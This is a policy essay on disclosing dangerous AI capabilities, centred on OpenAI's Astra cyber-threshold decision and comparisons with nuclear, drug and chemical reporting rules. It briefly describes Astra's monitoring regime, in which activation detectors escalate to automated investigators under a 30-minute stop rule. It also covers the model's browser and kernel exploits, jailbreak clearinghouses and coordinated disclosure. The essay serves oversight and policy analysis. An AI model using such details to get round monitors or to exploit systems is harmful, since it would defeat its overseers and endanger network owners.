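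Testing a model without safeguards may require building a special version, because many developers train a model to be useful and to refuse harmful requests at the same time. Results with safeguards on reflect only the jailbreaks that testers have thought of so far.

### Astra, from August 7 to September 3

OpenAI's handling of Astra is the clearest example so far of a developer announcing a dangerous result before release. A model meets OpenAI's strictest threshold for hacking, called Critical, if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal.

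On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it "cannot rule out" that Astra had crossed this threshold. It had reached that conclusion the night before, after several days of tests. It published no scores, and it paused any work on Astra that didn't yet meet stricter security rules. Altman said OpenAI needed "a little longer to do this safely", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI pauses AI model work amid cyber concerns* (2026). A White House official said the company had "voluntarily informed" the administration of the delay, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over 'critical' cyber risk*, thought this might be the first time a leading developer had slowed down because of what its own model could do.

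On August 18, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) described the new safeguards. Detectors inspected the model's internal activity at every step and passed anything suspicious to more thorough automated investigators. If these found a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff were expected to stop the work unless they could establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. The monitoring used roughly a fifth as much computing power as the work itself. OpenAI had also stopped one kind of training on its newest models for two weeks, partly because of the Hugging Face breach, and its largest planned training run was still on hold.

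On September 1, OpenAI confirmed that Astra had crossed the threshold and disclosed that it had restarted the large training run on August 28. It wouldn't give a release date, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), but it released the model two days later and at first limited the model's most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers.

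The system card shows how much judgment went into the confirmation. OpenAI's experts asked Astra to attack a widely used browser and the core of an operating system without hints. Astra broke into a version of the browser after 29 hours, but the experts found that this version lacked some of the usual protections. Astra needed another 12 hours to break into the official release. It broke into the operating system within 12 hours. In tests by Irregular, an outside security company, Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges, compared with 34 for Sol, but Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target.

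The first condition requires success against "many" hardened systems, but the card describes only two in any detail. OpenAI may have had more evidence than it published, and choosing the stricter grade was the cautious decision. But a less cautious company could have graded the same results one level lower.

OpenAI then concluded that Astra's safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm", which is a claim about risk but doesn't include a number. Lewis's group could find the errors in the Reactor Safety Study because Rasmussen's team had published its calculations. Outsiders can't check OpenAI's conclusion this way, because the card only summarizes a longer internal report on the safeguards. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a group of company leaders recommends which safeguards a model needs, the company's leadership decides, and a board committee oversees the decision.

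### Astra under the older industries' deadlines

No law required OpenAI to announce anything on August 7. SB 53 required a public report only when the model was released. The table shows how the older industries' deadlines would apply to Astra if each were counted from the night of August 6. The 8-K row uses the AI item that Strauss and colleagues proposed, since the current form has no suitable item.

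| Rules | Who reports to whom | First report due | Who decides when work resumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear event report | Plant operator to the NRC | Morning of August 7 | The operator, within limits the NRC has approved |
| Form 8-K with an AI item | Listed company to investors | August 12 | The company |
| Drug trial safety report | Drug company to the FDA and the doctors running its trials | August 21 | The FDA, if it has imposed a hold |
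| What OpenAI did | OpenAI to the public and the White House | August 7 | OpenAI |

OpenAI was about as fast as a nuclear operator would have to be. The closest nuclear reporting trigger is a plant in an "unanalyzed condition" that significantly degrades safety, which the operator must report within eight hours. Like "cannot rule out", it covers a danger that nobody has finished measuring. The NRC would normally have posted the operator's initial report on its website by Monday, August 10. A written report would have been due by October 5, a month after the system card came out.

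Under the drug rules, a report would have taken longer and the FDA would have kept it confidential, but the agency would have made the most important decision instead of OpenAI. If the FDA had imposed a hold and OpenAI had answered every objection on August 18, the agency could have taken until September 17 to reply, two weeks after the actual release. OpenAI would also have needed permission to restart its paused training, whereas it actually told the public four days after restarting.

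An AI item on Form 8-K would not have applied to OpenAI, because it isn't a listed company. A listed developer might well have had to report the delay to such an important model, but not necessarily the test result that led to the delay.

None of these rules would have required OpenAI to estimate the chance that someone would use Astra to cause a disaster. They also wouldn't have required its competitors to test their own models for the same ability, although models with similar skills usually follow within months.

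The rules also depend on when the company decides it has something to report. OpenAI started counting its reporting period when it could no longer rule out the danger. Another developer could have kept testing until it was sure. If it had taken as long as OpenAI did to confirm the result, its first notice would have come on September 1, two days before the release.

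## Does a duty to disclose make companies test less?

A developer that had never tested Astra's hacking abilities would have had nothing to report under any of these deadlines. Most disclosure rules apply only to what a company knows, so a company that expects bad news can avoid reporting it by not finding out. If enough companies did that, a disclosure law could leave the public knowing less than before.

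Companies have other reasons not to test for harm, as Wagner explains in *Commons Ignorance* (2004). Safety tests are expensive, and customers rarely reward a good result because they can't check it. A clean result in rats rules out only a few kinds of harm, whereas a tumor is bad news for the company even if nobody knows what it means for people. Injured customers usually have to prove in court that the product hurt them, and the company's own research may be the evidence they need.

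In 1980, federal health officials linked tampons to toxic shock syndrome, a sometimes fatal illness, and asked the manufacturers for safety research, but received almost none. Johnson & Johnson had received 150 of the more serious complaints about tampons since 1975, but it had still not studied whether tampons were related to vaginal infections when a customer's lawsuit came to trial. Doing little research can also hurt a company. Merrell Dow did little safety research on its morning-sickness drug Bendectin and lost early lawsuits over birth defects, although later evidence suggested that the drug caused few or none.

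These companies had enough reason to avoid research even though no disclosure law drove their decisions. The question is how much more a duty to publish would discourage research.

### A test that costs 2

Suppose many companies each make a product that buyers can't judge for themselves. Half the products are worth $10 million more than average and half are worth $10 million less. Buyers pay what they think a product is worth. A company can run a $2 million test that shows which kind it has.

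If the law makes companies publish every result, buyers know that a silent company hasn't tested, so they value its product at the average, which is 0. A company that tests has an equal chance of +10 and −10, which also averages 0, but the test costs 2. Testing therefore leaves it with −2 on average, so it does better by not testing.

If companies may instead withhold their results, a company with a good result publishes it and gets +10. Buyers expect every company to test, so they assume that one that publishes nothing is hiding a bad result, and they value its product at −10. A company that tests therefore still expects −2. But a company that doesn't test has nothing to publish, so buyers value its product at −10 too. Testing is now better by 8, so every company tests and the buyers' assumption is correct.

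| | Companies must publish every result | Companies may withhold results |
|---|---|---|
| Expected outcome of testing | −2 | −2 |
| Outcome of not testing | 0 | −10 |
| What the company does | Doesn't test | Tests |

Buyers couldn't go on believing that silent companies hadn't tested. If buyers valued silence at 0, a company could test, publish a good result for +10 and hide a bad one for 0. It would average 5, or 3 after paying for the test. Companies would therefore start testing, and buyers would soon suspect silent ones of hiding bad results.

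In this example, companies don't test if they have to disclose the results, so buyers learn nothing, whereas buyers learn everything if companies are allowed to keep results secret. The companies would prefer mandatory disclosure because it saves each of them the cost of the test.

### Polinsky and Shavell's model

In *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, the law and economics scholars Polinsky and Shavell (2010) analyze a less extreme version. Each company makes a different product and doesn't know how much harm the product will do to buyers. It can pay to find out, at a cost that varies by company. Buyers know how risky products are in general, but not which companies have tested. A company can prove a result, for example by having an independent body confirm it, but it can't prove that it has no result. The government can at least sometimes discover a result that a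 company hides, because it can demand documents and testimony under oath.

Because some companies find testing too expensive, a company's silence suggests a bad result but doesn't prove one. Suppose the test costs 2 for 50 companies and 20 for another 50. If companies may withhold results, only the first 50 test. On average, 25 of them get good results and publish them. The other 25 get bad results and stay silent, and buyers can't tell them from the 50 that never tested. The average silent product is worth 25 × −10 divided by 75, or about −3.3. A company that can test for 2 has an even chance of getting +10 or −3.3, which averages about +1.3 after the cost of the test. That is better than the −3.3 it would get without testing, so it still tests. But buyers pay 6.7 too much for each of the 25 bad products and 3.3 too little for each untested one.

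Polinsky and Shavell show that, in their model, more companies test when they may withhold results, because they can hide bad news and because buyers are suspicious of companies that publish nothing. Companies still have some reason to test under a duty to disclose, since knowing a product's risk lets them set a more profitable price. With that duty, buyers also learn about the bad results that companies do find, and they don't wrongly suspect companies with untested products of hiding bad results. Either rule can be better for society, and Polinsky and Shavell could not find a simple condition that shows which.

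Their result holds if companies pay for harm only when they have been careless. If companies must compensate every victim in full, however careful they were, buyers don't need to worry about the danger, so the two disclosure rules have the same effect.

The model fits AI imperfectly because it assumes that a product harms the people who buy it, whereas an AI catastrophe would mostly hurt people who had never bought the AI. If customers don't mind a danger to others, they won't penalize a developer for staying silent about it, so the developer loses that reason to test, even if it is allowed to keep the results secret. Making developers compensate every victim would restore some of the incentive to test, but no company could pay for the largest disasters.

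The model also leaves out repairs, because each company chooses its precautions before it learns the test result. AI developers, however, test largely so that they can add safeguards. Suppose a company in the first example can improve a bad product from −10 to −4, net of repair costs. Even if it must publish everything, testing now brings an average of 3, or 1 after the cost of the test, compared with 0 for not testing. A duty to disclose should therefore discourage testing less when the developer can fix what it finds.

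### When testing is compulsory

Drug companies and nuclear operators can't skip testing to avoid bad results. The FDA won't approve a drug without trials, and a reactor's license requires its operator to test pumps and emergency generators on a schedule. Polinsky and Shavell agree that if the government could perfectly control what companies test, it should also make them disclose the results.

They doubt that regulators usually know enough to do this. American bicycle makers, for example, must test their brakes for a 150-pound rider but not for a heavier one. Mattress makers must test how well a mattress resists fire but not whether the smoke is poisonous. A company can therefore pass the required test without ever running one that would reveal a danger.

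This is a particular problem for AI because test results depend heavily on how hard the testers try. Suppose the law required the payroll test, and poor tools cut the model's chance of success on each attempt from 40 percent to 15 percent. The chance of the model scoring below the threshold of five successes in 20 attempts would rise from about 5 percent to 83 percent. If it did score below the threshold, the developer would have complied with the law without having an alarming result to publish.

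### What happened in drugs and chemicals

After the 2007 law required companies to post drug trial results, including failures, they became about 5 percent more likely to suspend a drug project and started fewer new ones, according to *Information Disclosure and Peer Innovation* (Hsu, Lee and colleagues, 2024). The changes were larger for diseases that companies mainly studied. The law should have mattered most for those diseases, because medical journals had already pushed university researchers to register their trials.

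Hsu and colleagues think companies were learning from their rivals' failures rather than avoiding disclosure. Before the law, a company was less likely to drop a project after its rivals dropped theirs, as one would expect if it foresaw less competition. After the law, companies could read why a rival's drug had failed, and such failures made them more likely to drop their own projects. Serious adverse events among patients also fell. But the lost research may have done harm. Hsu and colleagues estimate that people would have lost 7.6 million fewer years of life to certain diseases if companies had invested as heavily in those diseases as in others.

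In 2017 the FDA tightened the rules on posting results. Cunningham, Ederer and colleagues found in *Disclosure and the Pace of Drug Development* that companies then reported 75 percent of their unsuccessful mid-stage trials within two years, up from 60 percent. But the median trial also took longer, rising from about 700 days to 900. Companies followed nearly 70 percent of first-stage trials with another trial within a year before the change, and less than half after it. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that companies were waiting to see their rivals' results before spending more of their own money. Most of these findings compare trials before and after the change, so rising costs or new trial methods could explain part of the difference.

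AI developers might also wait for one another to run tests, because their models tend to have similar abilities. A drug company that waits delays its own drug, which it can't sell without a trial, but an AI developer could release its model and let a competitor pay for the testing.

Chemical companies were in a position more like AI developers'. Section 8(e) made them report evidence of substantial risks, but they didn't have to test a new chemical unless the EPA ordered it. GAO's *Chemical Regulation* (2005), a report by Congress's auditors, found that only about 15 percent of their notices about new chemicals contained any health or safety test data. Of the 62,000 chemicals already on the market when the EPA began its reviews in 1979, the agency had ordered tests on fewer than 200 by the time of the report. To order a test, it already needed evidence that a chemical might be dangerous,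 or that companies made a lot of it and exposure might be substantial. Congress gave the agency more authority to require testing in 2016.

The model predicts this pattern, but that doesn't prove that the duty to disclose reduced testing. GAO blamed the time and expense of the tests, some of which took over a year and cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. Companies might have tested just as little even if they could have kept every result secret.

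### The EPA's audit amnesty

Around 1990, some chemical companies complained that the EPA's high penalties for late reports discouraged them from searching their files for old studies. The EPA said its rules hadn't changed, but in February 1991 it offered an amnesty. The EPA's *Registration and Agreement for TSCA Section 8(e) Compliance Audit Program* (1991) required a company that searched its files to pay $6,000 for each overdue study, or $15,000 if it involved effects in people, up to a total of $1 million. The EPA would then drop its other civil claims over the late reporting of those studies.

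These penalties were low compared with the legal maximum at the time, which was $25,000 a day. At that rate, a study submitted one year late could in theory have cost a company more than $9 million. A company that submitted 167 ordinary studies reached the $1 million limit and could submit the rest at no further charge. But it could still face the usual penalties for a study that it had found and wrongly decided not to submit.

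By 1996, the EPA had settled with 123 companies, which had sent in more than 10,000 reports, an average of over 80 each. Companies evidently had a great deal of unreported evidence and were willing to look for it once they knew what it would cost them. But the EPA had warned that it would pursue companies that stayed out, so fear may have mattered as much as leniency. The amnesty shows how a government can bring out old results, but because the companies had already done the studies, it doesn't show how to encourage new tests.

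The amnesty also failed to get DuPont to report its evidence that PFOA, the Teflon chemical, could reach a fetus. Reporting it would have cost a participating company $15,000, a tiny fraction of the penalty DuPont later paid. DuPont may have held back because the amnesty covered only the EPA's own claims, not lawsuits by people who had drunk water contaminated with PFOA. A report could have alerted those people.

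### Which AI tests the law requires

No American law requires a developer to run any particular dangerous-capability evaluation. SB 53 holds large developers only to the tests they promise in their own frameworks, and the federal testing program is voluntary. The EU's AI Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to evaluate them, including through adversarial testing, in which testers try to make a model misbehave.

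American developers therefore have a duty to disclose but only a weak duty to test, much like the chemical companies. Outsiders could easily miss a decline in testing, because SB 53 has been in force for less than a year and they don't know how many tests developers ran before it took effect.

If a duty to disclose made companies test less, they would probably cut biology tests more than hacking tests. Customers pay for models that find software flaws, so developers will measure that ability regardless of the law. Testing whether a model can help a beginner grow a virus has much less commercial value, and a bad result mostly brings expense. Skipping such tests would still carry a legal risk, because a developer that had never looked for a danger would find it hard to persuade a court that it had been careful.

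### Protecting the incentive to test

Lawmakers could offer a safe harbor, which protects a company from certain penalties if it meets set conditions. The EPA has a standing policy that waives much of the penalty for a company that finds a violation through its own audit, reports it within 21 days and corrects it. An AI version could prevent the state from basing a fine on a promptly reported result. The developer in the payroll example could then report its eight successes without fear of a fine, but it should remain liable if it released the model without filters and a criminal used it. Otherwise a company could escape responsibility for a danger just by reporting it.

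Delayed publication would let a developer announce a problem and its solution together. In the earlier example, customers might value a product at −10 if they heard about the fault at once, but at −4 if they heard after the repair. The delay could then make testing worthwhile. The delay would need a fixed limit, because a developer could otherwise put off publication indefinitely by saying it was still working on the problem. It would also leave hospitals and banks less time to strengthen their own defenses.

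Developers who reported only to a regulator would avoid most of the commercial damage, but everyone else would depend on the regulator to read the reports and act. In 2025 the EPA cleared a backlog of more than 3,000 section 8(e) reports, 920 of which staff had marked as high interest. If an AI agency fell that far behind with confidential reports, nobody else could respond in the meantime.

Safe harbors, delays and confidential reports all make a bad result less damaging to the company. Lawmakers could instead make skipping the test more damaging. In the first example, companies with a duty to disclose skip the test because buyers treat an untested product as average. If the law treated an untested AI model as if it had crossed the developer's threshold, the developer would have to apply its strongest safeguards until it had evidence they weren't needed. Testing would again be the better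 choice, even if the developer had to publish every result.

Drug law already works this way, and the EPA takes a milder approach to new chemicals. When it has no test data, it estimates toxicity from similar chemicals, using methods that GAO says err on the side of caution. A company with a safe chemical may therefore gain by testing it. For AI, someone other than the developer would have to decide which tests count, or the developer could choose an easy test to clear its model.

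## Does publishing the findings help attackers?

A developer may want to withhold a bad result for security reasons, not just to avoid embarrassment, because a full account of how its model broke into a network could teach criminals to do the same. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) faced this problem in the late 1990s, when it was preparing to put thousands of worst-case chemical accident scenarios on the internet.

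### The worst-case scenarios and the FBI

The Clean Air Act requires the government to make chemical plants' risk management plans available to the public. The EPA designed an electronic form for the plans, and many members of its advisory committee wanted them online. The FBI and the intelligence agencies objected to posting the sections on worst-case and alternative scenarios. Anyone in the world could have searched those sections, without leaving a record, for the plant whose destruction would hurt the most people. The EPA agreed to keep them offline, but anyone could still have requested the electronic files under the Freedom of Information Act and posted them.

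Congress closed that route in August 1999 with the *Chemical Safety Information, Site Security and Fuels Regulatory Relief Act*, which exempted the scenarios from freedom of information requests for at least a year while the government assessed the danger of posting them and the safety benefits of openness. Officials could describe a scenario to residents in their own words, but they faced criminal fines of up to $1 million a year for willfully handing out copies. Plants could still publish their own scenarios.

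The Department of Justice studied the danger in its *Assessment of the Increased Risk of Terrorist or Other Criminal Activity* (2000). No terrorist had yet caused a toxic release at an American plant, but in the previous two years police had twice caught domestic groups plotting one. The proposed rule, the EPA and Department of Justice's *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements; Risk Management Programs Under the Clean Air Act* (2000), summarizes how the assessment ranked the contents of a risk management plan by their usefulness to an attacker.

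| Part of the scenario | Use to an attacker | Where the public can see it |
|---|---|---|
| How far the gas would travel, how many people live there, nearby schools and hospitals | Greatest, because it allows a comparison of targets | Reading rooms |
| The chemical, the quantity and how it escapes | Appreciable | Reading rooms |
| Safety systems, such as walls and shut-off valves | Least, or already public elsewhere | Online |

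An attacker with explosives could break open a chemical tank without much help, but would need to know which tank to choose. Knowing how far the chemical could spread and how many people it would endanger would help the attacker choose. Unfortunately, neighbors most want to know the same things.

In five years, plants covered by the rule had reported about 1,900 serious accidents, which killed 33 people and injured 8,300. The EPA studied the benefits of openness and expected it to reduce accidents significantly, but only if people could get the information easily. Local committees already held chemical inventories for about 560,000 facilities but received only about 3,500 requests a year, or one for every 160 facilities. By contrast, a website that ranked polluters and explained the health effects, run by the Environmental Defense Fund, drew more than half a million page views a month.

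Several critics called both studies fundamentally flawed because neither estimated how many lives disclosure would save or how many deaths it would cause. The Department of Justice and EPA replied in their final rule, *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements; Risk Management Programs Under the Clean Air Act* (2000), that they lacked the data for such estimates and didn't need them to decide how to distribute the information.

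Better data might not have settled the matter, because even an unmeasurably small increase in the chance of an attack could have cancelled the benefit of openness. As a rough calculation, suppose openness would have prevented a fifth of the accidental deaths, or about 1.3 a year. If it also raised the yearly chance of an attack that killed 2,000 people by about 1 in 1,500, the expected deaths from attacks would rise by about as much.

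### Fifty reading rooms

The agencies proposed at least 50 reading rooms around the country, and eCFR shows that the requirement is still in force. Visitors who show identification can read the scenarios for up to ten plants a month and take notes, but they can't make copies. At that rate, one person would need 125 years to read the scenarios for all 15,000 plants that had filed plans by 2000. The limit therefore makes it hard to compare targets, but it does much less to stop someone who has already chosen a plant and is willing to sign in.

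Residents can also enter an address on a website to see whether it might be in at least one plant's danger zone. Local emergency planners and fire departments may let people read the scenarios for plants in their area.

The compromise seems to have worked poorly for residents. By April 2000, the penalties were already discouraging local officials from obtaining the scenarios or talking about them, even though they applied only to willful disclosure. Residents must still travel to a reading room to find out how far a chemical cloud from a nearby plant could spread.

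The restrictions then went beyond the original compromise. After the September 11, 2001 attacks, the EPA took the rest of the plans off its website. In 2003 it proposed removing worst-case details from their executive summaries, which the 1999 act had left open to the public, according to ISHN's *EPA wants to revise risk management plans* (2003). It adopted the change in 2004.

The EPA put the less sensitive parts of the risk management plans online in a search tool in March 2024 and took it down in May 2025, according to Coming Clean, a group that campaigns on toxic chemicals. Outside researchers rebuilt the tool from EPA data, which anyone can request. Taking the tool down therefore inconvenienced residents without keeping much from a determined attacker. By April 2026, the EPA's *How to Access Risk Management Plan Information* again listed a public data tool among the options.

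Rescuers have had problems too, though not always because of the 1999 act. In 2017 floodwater from Hurricane Harvey cut the power to refrigerators at Arkema's plant in Crosby, Texas, and the chemicals inside caught fire. The company at first declined to publish a full inventory, saying it had to balance the public's right to know against security. Twenty-one people sought medical attention, including police officers who had driven through the fumes. The plant didn't have to file a scenario for the chemicals that burned, so the scenarios in the reading rooms wouldn't have helped the officers.

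It is hard to tell whether the restrictions stopped any attacks, because no terrorist is known to have caused a mass-casualty release at an American plant either before or since 1999. Keeping the scenarios off the internet also didn't make the plants themselves more secure. Congress didn't give the Department of Homeland Security power to regulate plant security until 2006, and it let that power lapse in 2023.

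### Two kinds of nuclear secrecy

Nuclear regulators have kept secrets that had little to do with attackers. In 1957 the Atomic Energy Commission published a Brookhaven National Laboratory study estimating that a severe reactor accident could kill up to 3,400 people. The commission ordered an update in 1964, as Congress prepared to renew the Price-Anderson Act. Reactors had become much larger, and the draft update estimated up to 45,000 deaths in the worst case. The team couldn't show how unlikely such an accident was, so publishing the draft would have given readers a death toll without a probability.

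The commission told Congress in general terms that an accident could be worse than the 1957 study had estimated, but it didn't publish the draft. The papers, which opponents of nuclear power obtained in 1973, showed that officials had worried about the effect on public opinion. The draft described a hypothetical reactor, so it couldn't have helped a saboteur choose a target.

The NRC had a stronger case for secrecy after September 11. In October 2001 it took its whole website offline, then restored pages as staff reviewed them. A detailed plan of a plant's guard posts or safety equipment could clearly help an attacker, and most people living nearby don't need one.

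But a rule made for security can hide an accident. In 2004 the NRC began withholding nearly all documents about a plant in Erwin, Tennessee, that makes fuel for the navy's reactors. In March 2006 about nine gallons of highly enriched uranium solution leaked there. If enough had collected in a nearby elevator pit, it could have started a nuclear chain reaction and killed workers. The public didn't find out until 2007, when the NRC mentioned the leak in a report to Congress. After members of Congress complained, the agency released many of the documents. It could have announced the leak a year earlier without revealing any secrets about how the fuel is made.

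These cases suggest two ways to tell whether secrecy protects the public or someone's reputation. One is to ask what an attacker could do with the information that they couldn't do already. The other is to ask whether the organization also withholds good news of the same kind. If the developer in the payroll example had announced that its previous model scored zero out of 20, it would have trouble arguing that eight out of 20 was too dangerous to publish. This second check isn't conclusive, because only a high score shows thieves which model is worth stealing. But the developer should at least have to explain why it published one score and withheld the other.

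Secrecy justified by safety should also end once the danger has passed. Anthropic's and OpenAI's confidentiality agreements for biological and chemical jailbreaks have no time limit, so they don't meet this standard. Barton-Cooper and Gleave think the agreements do more to protect the companies' reputations than the public. A jailbreak that one developer has fixed might still work on a competitor's model, which justifies keeping the exact prompts secret for longer, but not hiding that the jailbreak existed, how serious it was or how long it took to fix.

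### Sorting the contents of an AI report

Chemical regulators treated the consequences of an attack as more sensitive than the means. For AI, the means are often more sensitive, because a criminal who wants to break into a company can easily find one to attack but may not know how to get past its defenses.

| Part of the report | Value to the public | Value to an attacker | Who should see it |
|---|---|---|---|
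| The model crossed a threshold | High: shows that it needs stronger safeguards | Low | Everyone |
| The score and the conditions of the test | High: lets outsiders check the developer's conclusion | Usually low, but it shows which model is worth stealing | Everyone, with rare exceptions |
| The test questions | Moderate: show whether the test was any good | Low to high, depending on the subject | Independent testers, with a harmless sample for the public |
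| The method that worked | Low for most people, high for owners of affected systems | High | Those owners and a specialist agency, at least until they have a fix |

In the payroll example, the developer would publish the score and the threshold. Independent testers would see the design of the test network. Only the responsible agency, companies with the same weaknesses and the makers of their software would learn how the model got in.

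Announcing that a model has crossed a threshold can give people ideas. In 1999 Ayman al-Zawahiri, then a leading figure in al-Qaeda, wrote that the group had noticed biological weapons only because its enemies kept saying how easy they were to make. But newspapers have reported for years that AI might help people make such weapons, so terrorists would probably learn little from one more announcement. A developer's customers and regulators would learn much more, because the announcement concerns a particular model.

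There is also an innocent reason for hiding test questions. If they appear online, later models may be trained on them and could then score well by remembering the answers. An independent tester who has seen the questions can vouch for them instead. The STREAM reporting standard allows this approach for details that would help someone build a weapon.

Findings about biological risks are harder to publish safely than findings about software flaws. A software company can repair a flaw and then let researchers publish it, but a method for making a dangerous virus might have to stay secret indefinitely, because nobody can make the human body resist every possible virus. An independent check is more important in that case, since outsiders will never see the evidence themselves.

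### Coordinated disclosure

Computer security researchers already have a procedure for findings that help both attackers and defenders. They tell a product's maker about a flaw privately, then wait a limited time before publishing it. The Computer Emergency Response Team Coordination Center, an American body set up in 1988, passes reports of flaws to all affected companies. It normally publishes a flaw after 45 days, whether or not the companies have fixed it.

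Suppose a repair takes three months, and each month there is a 5 percent chance that criminals find the flaw on their own. If the researcher publishes at once, criminals can exploit the flaw for three months. If the researcher waits, the chance that criminals find it before the repair is only about 14 percent. But if the company puts off the repair for two years because nobody outside knows about the flaw, that chance rises to about 71 percent. A deadline makes the company act while criminals are still unlikely to have found the flaw.

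Better AI models shorten how long a flaw is likely to stay secret. If criminals with a capable model had a 20 percent chance each month of finding the flaw, they would have about a 49 percent chance of finding it within three months.

*Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (O'Brien, Ee and colleagues, 2024) proposes a version of this procedure for AI abilities that could be used for good or harm. "Finders", such as developers and outside researchers, report evidence of a dangerous ability to a "coordinator", preferably a government office chosen by Congress. The coordinator decides which reports are important and passes them to "defenders", mainly government agencies responsible for a particular danger, which can investigate and prepare before the public hears about the ability.

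Under this scheme, the developer in the payroll example would report the eight successes to the coordinator before releasing the model. Agencies that protect computer networks could then repeat the test and warn hospitals and banks. They could also arrange for the developer to use the model to find weaknesses in important networks. O'Brien and colleagues describe a similar case, in which a developer and the government use a new hacking ability to defend critical infrastructure.

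The comparison with software flaws is limited because a flaw usually has an owner who can repair it. If a model can break into ordinary company networks, thousands of companies have to improve their defenses, and the coordinator can't warn them all without the news becoming public. The private period for such an ability should probably be short and be used mainly to prepare good advice.

Many of the experts O'Brien and colleagues interviewed also thought definitions of dangerous abilities were too vague. A company afraid of punishment might report everything and overwhelm the coordinator, while one unsure whether its report was legally protected might say nothing. The proposal also relied partly on President Biden's reporting order, which is no longer in force. O'Brien and colleagues wanted Congress to strengthen the reporting requirements, but Congress has not set up the system they proposed.

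Barton-Cooper and Gleave want a similar clearinghouse for jailbreaks, run by an independent organization. It would notify all affected developers and relevant government bodies at the same time, give the developers a limited time to fix the jailbreaks, and then help researchers publish. It would also publish how many jailbreaks it received for each model, how serious they were and how long they took to fix. The public could learn a great deal about a developer's safeguards from these figures, which would be of almost no use to an attacker.

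### The cryptography findings of December 2026

The US government and two AI developers recently had to decide how much to reveal about an unusually sensitive result. On December 2, 2026, the White House's cyber office (ONCD), the National Security Agency (NSA) and the federal cybersecurity agency (CISA) announced that AI companies had privately disclosed discoveries affecting the security of some encryption now in use. In their *Joint Statement from ONCD, NSA, and CISA on Recent Advances*, the agencies wrote that the discoveries did not present "an immediate and widespread threat". The NSA urged operators of classified systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, which is encryption designed to resist future quantum computers.

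Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) confirmed that their researchers had separately found weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and don't affect the government's post-quantum standards. The companies said they had promptly told the government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They had restricted access to the findings and would not publish their methods or "exact discovery timelines". They also planned to move their systems to the new encryption by mid-2027, several years earlier than they had intended.

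The companies didn't seem to be protecting their reputations, since finding such a weakness makes a model look impressive. On November 30 Anthropic had published other AI-assisted results, about the mathematics behind some post-quantum encryption. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) explains that the quantum attack in those results would need astronomical computing resources to threaten systems in use today. Anthropic therefore published a finding that attackers couldn't use and withheld one that they might be able to use.

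Withholding the method is easy to defend because organizations need time to replace their encryption. Withholding the dates is harder to defend, since they would give an attacker little help and would let outsiders judge whether the companies reported promptly.

The companies and the government also did not name the affected algorithms. Soghoian (2026) argues in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* that this caused needless alarm and could push organizations into a rushed, expensive upgrade. Some experts urged calm, while others tried to work out what was broken. One studied which algorithms the NSA wanted operators to drop and inferred which widely used kind was probably affected. If the inference is right, skilled attackers could have made it too, while ordinary companies were still unsure what to replace first. But a confirmed name would have been more useful to attackers than a guess, because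 they would have known where to focus.

Soghoian wants the government to brief independent cryptographers and let them speak publicly. He would also prefer the government to speak through the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which sets civilian encryption standards, because many cryptographers distrust the NSA. The NSA both protects American codes and breaks foreign ones, so it can benefit when a weakness goes unrepaired. In this case it told people to replace the old encryption, which suggests that it put defense first, at least after the companies had found the weaknesses.

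Shafi Goldwasser, an MIT cryptographer who won the 2012 Turing Award, supports careful disclosure when defenders need time to respond, but she doesn't support slowing the research. She argues that people trust encryption because it has survived determined attempts to break it, and that nobody can assume such discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. She has a commercial interest because she co-founded a company that sells encryption products, but her argument doesn't depend on that interest.

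Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have paused AI-powered cryptography research at the NSA's request, according to unnamed sources in a Reuters report published in The Jerusalem Post as *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*. The companies' joint statement didn't mention a pause. The sources said the NSA was also considering security clearances for people doing sensitive work and its own right to see important findings first. Altman said the government was right to decide "who sees what when".

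A pause makes some sense because a spy could steal each new attack, and another discovery might not change the advice to organizations, which already know they should replace their encryption. But a pause in the United States doesn't stop anyone elsewhere, and if the new encryption also has a weakness, defenders need to find it before they finish installing it. Giving the NSA the first look is less of a problem if it must pass findings on by a fixed date, just as national-security delays for Form 8-K have time limits. Without a deadline, the agency could keep a weakness for its own code-breaking while everyone else kept using the broken encryption.
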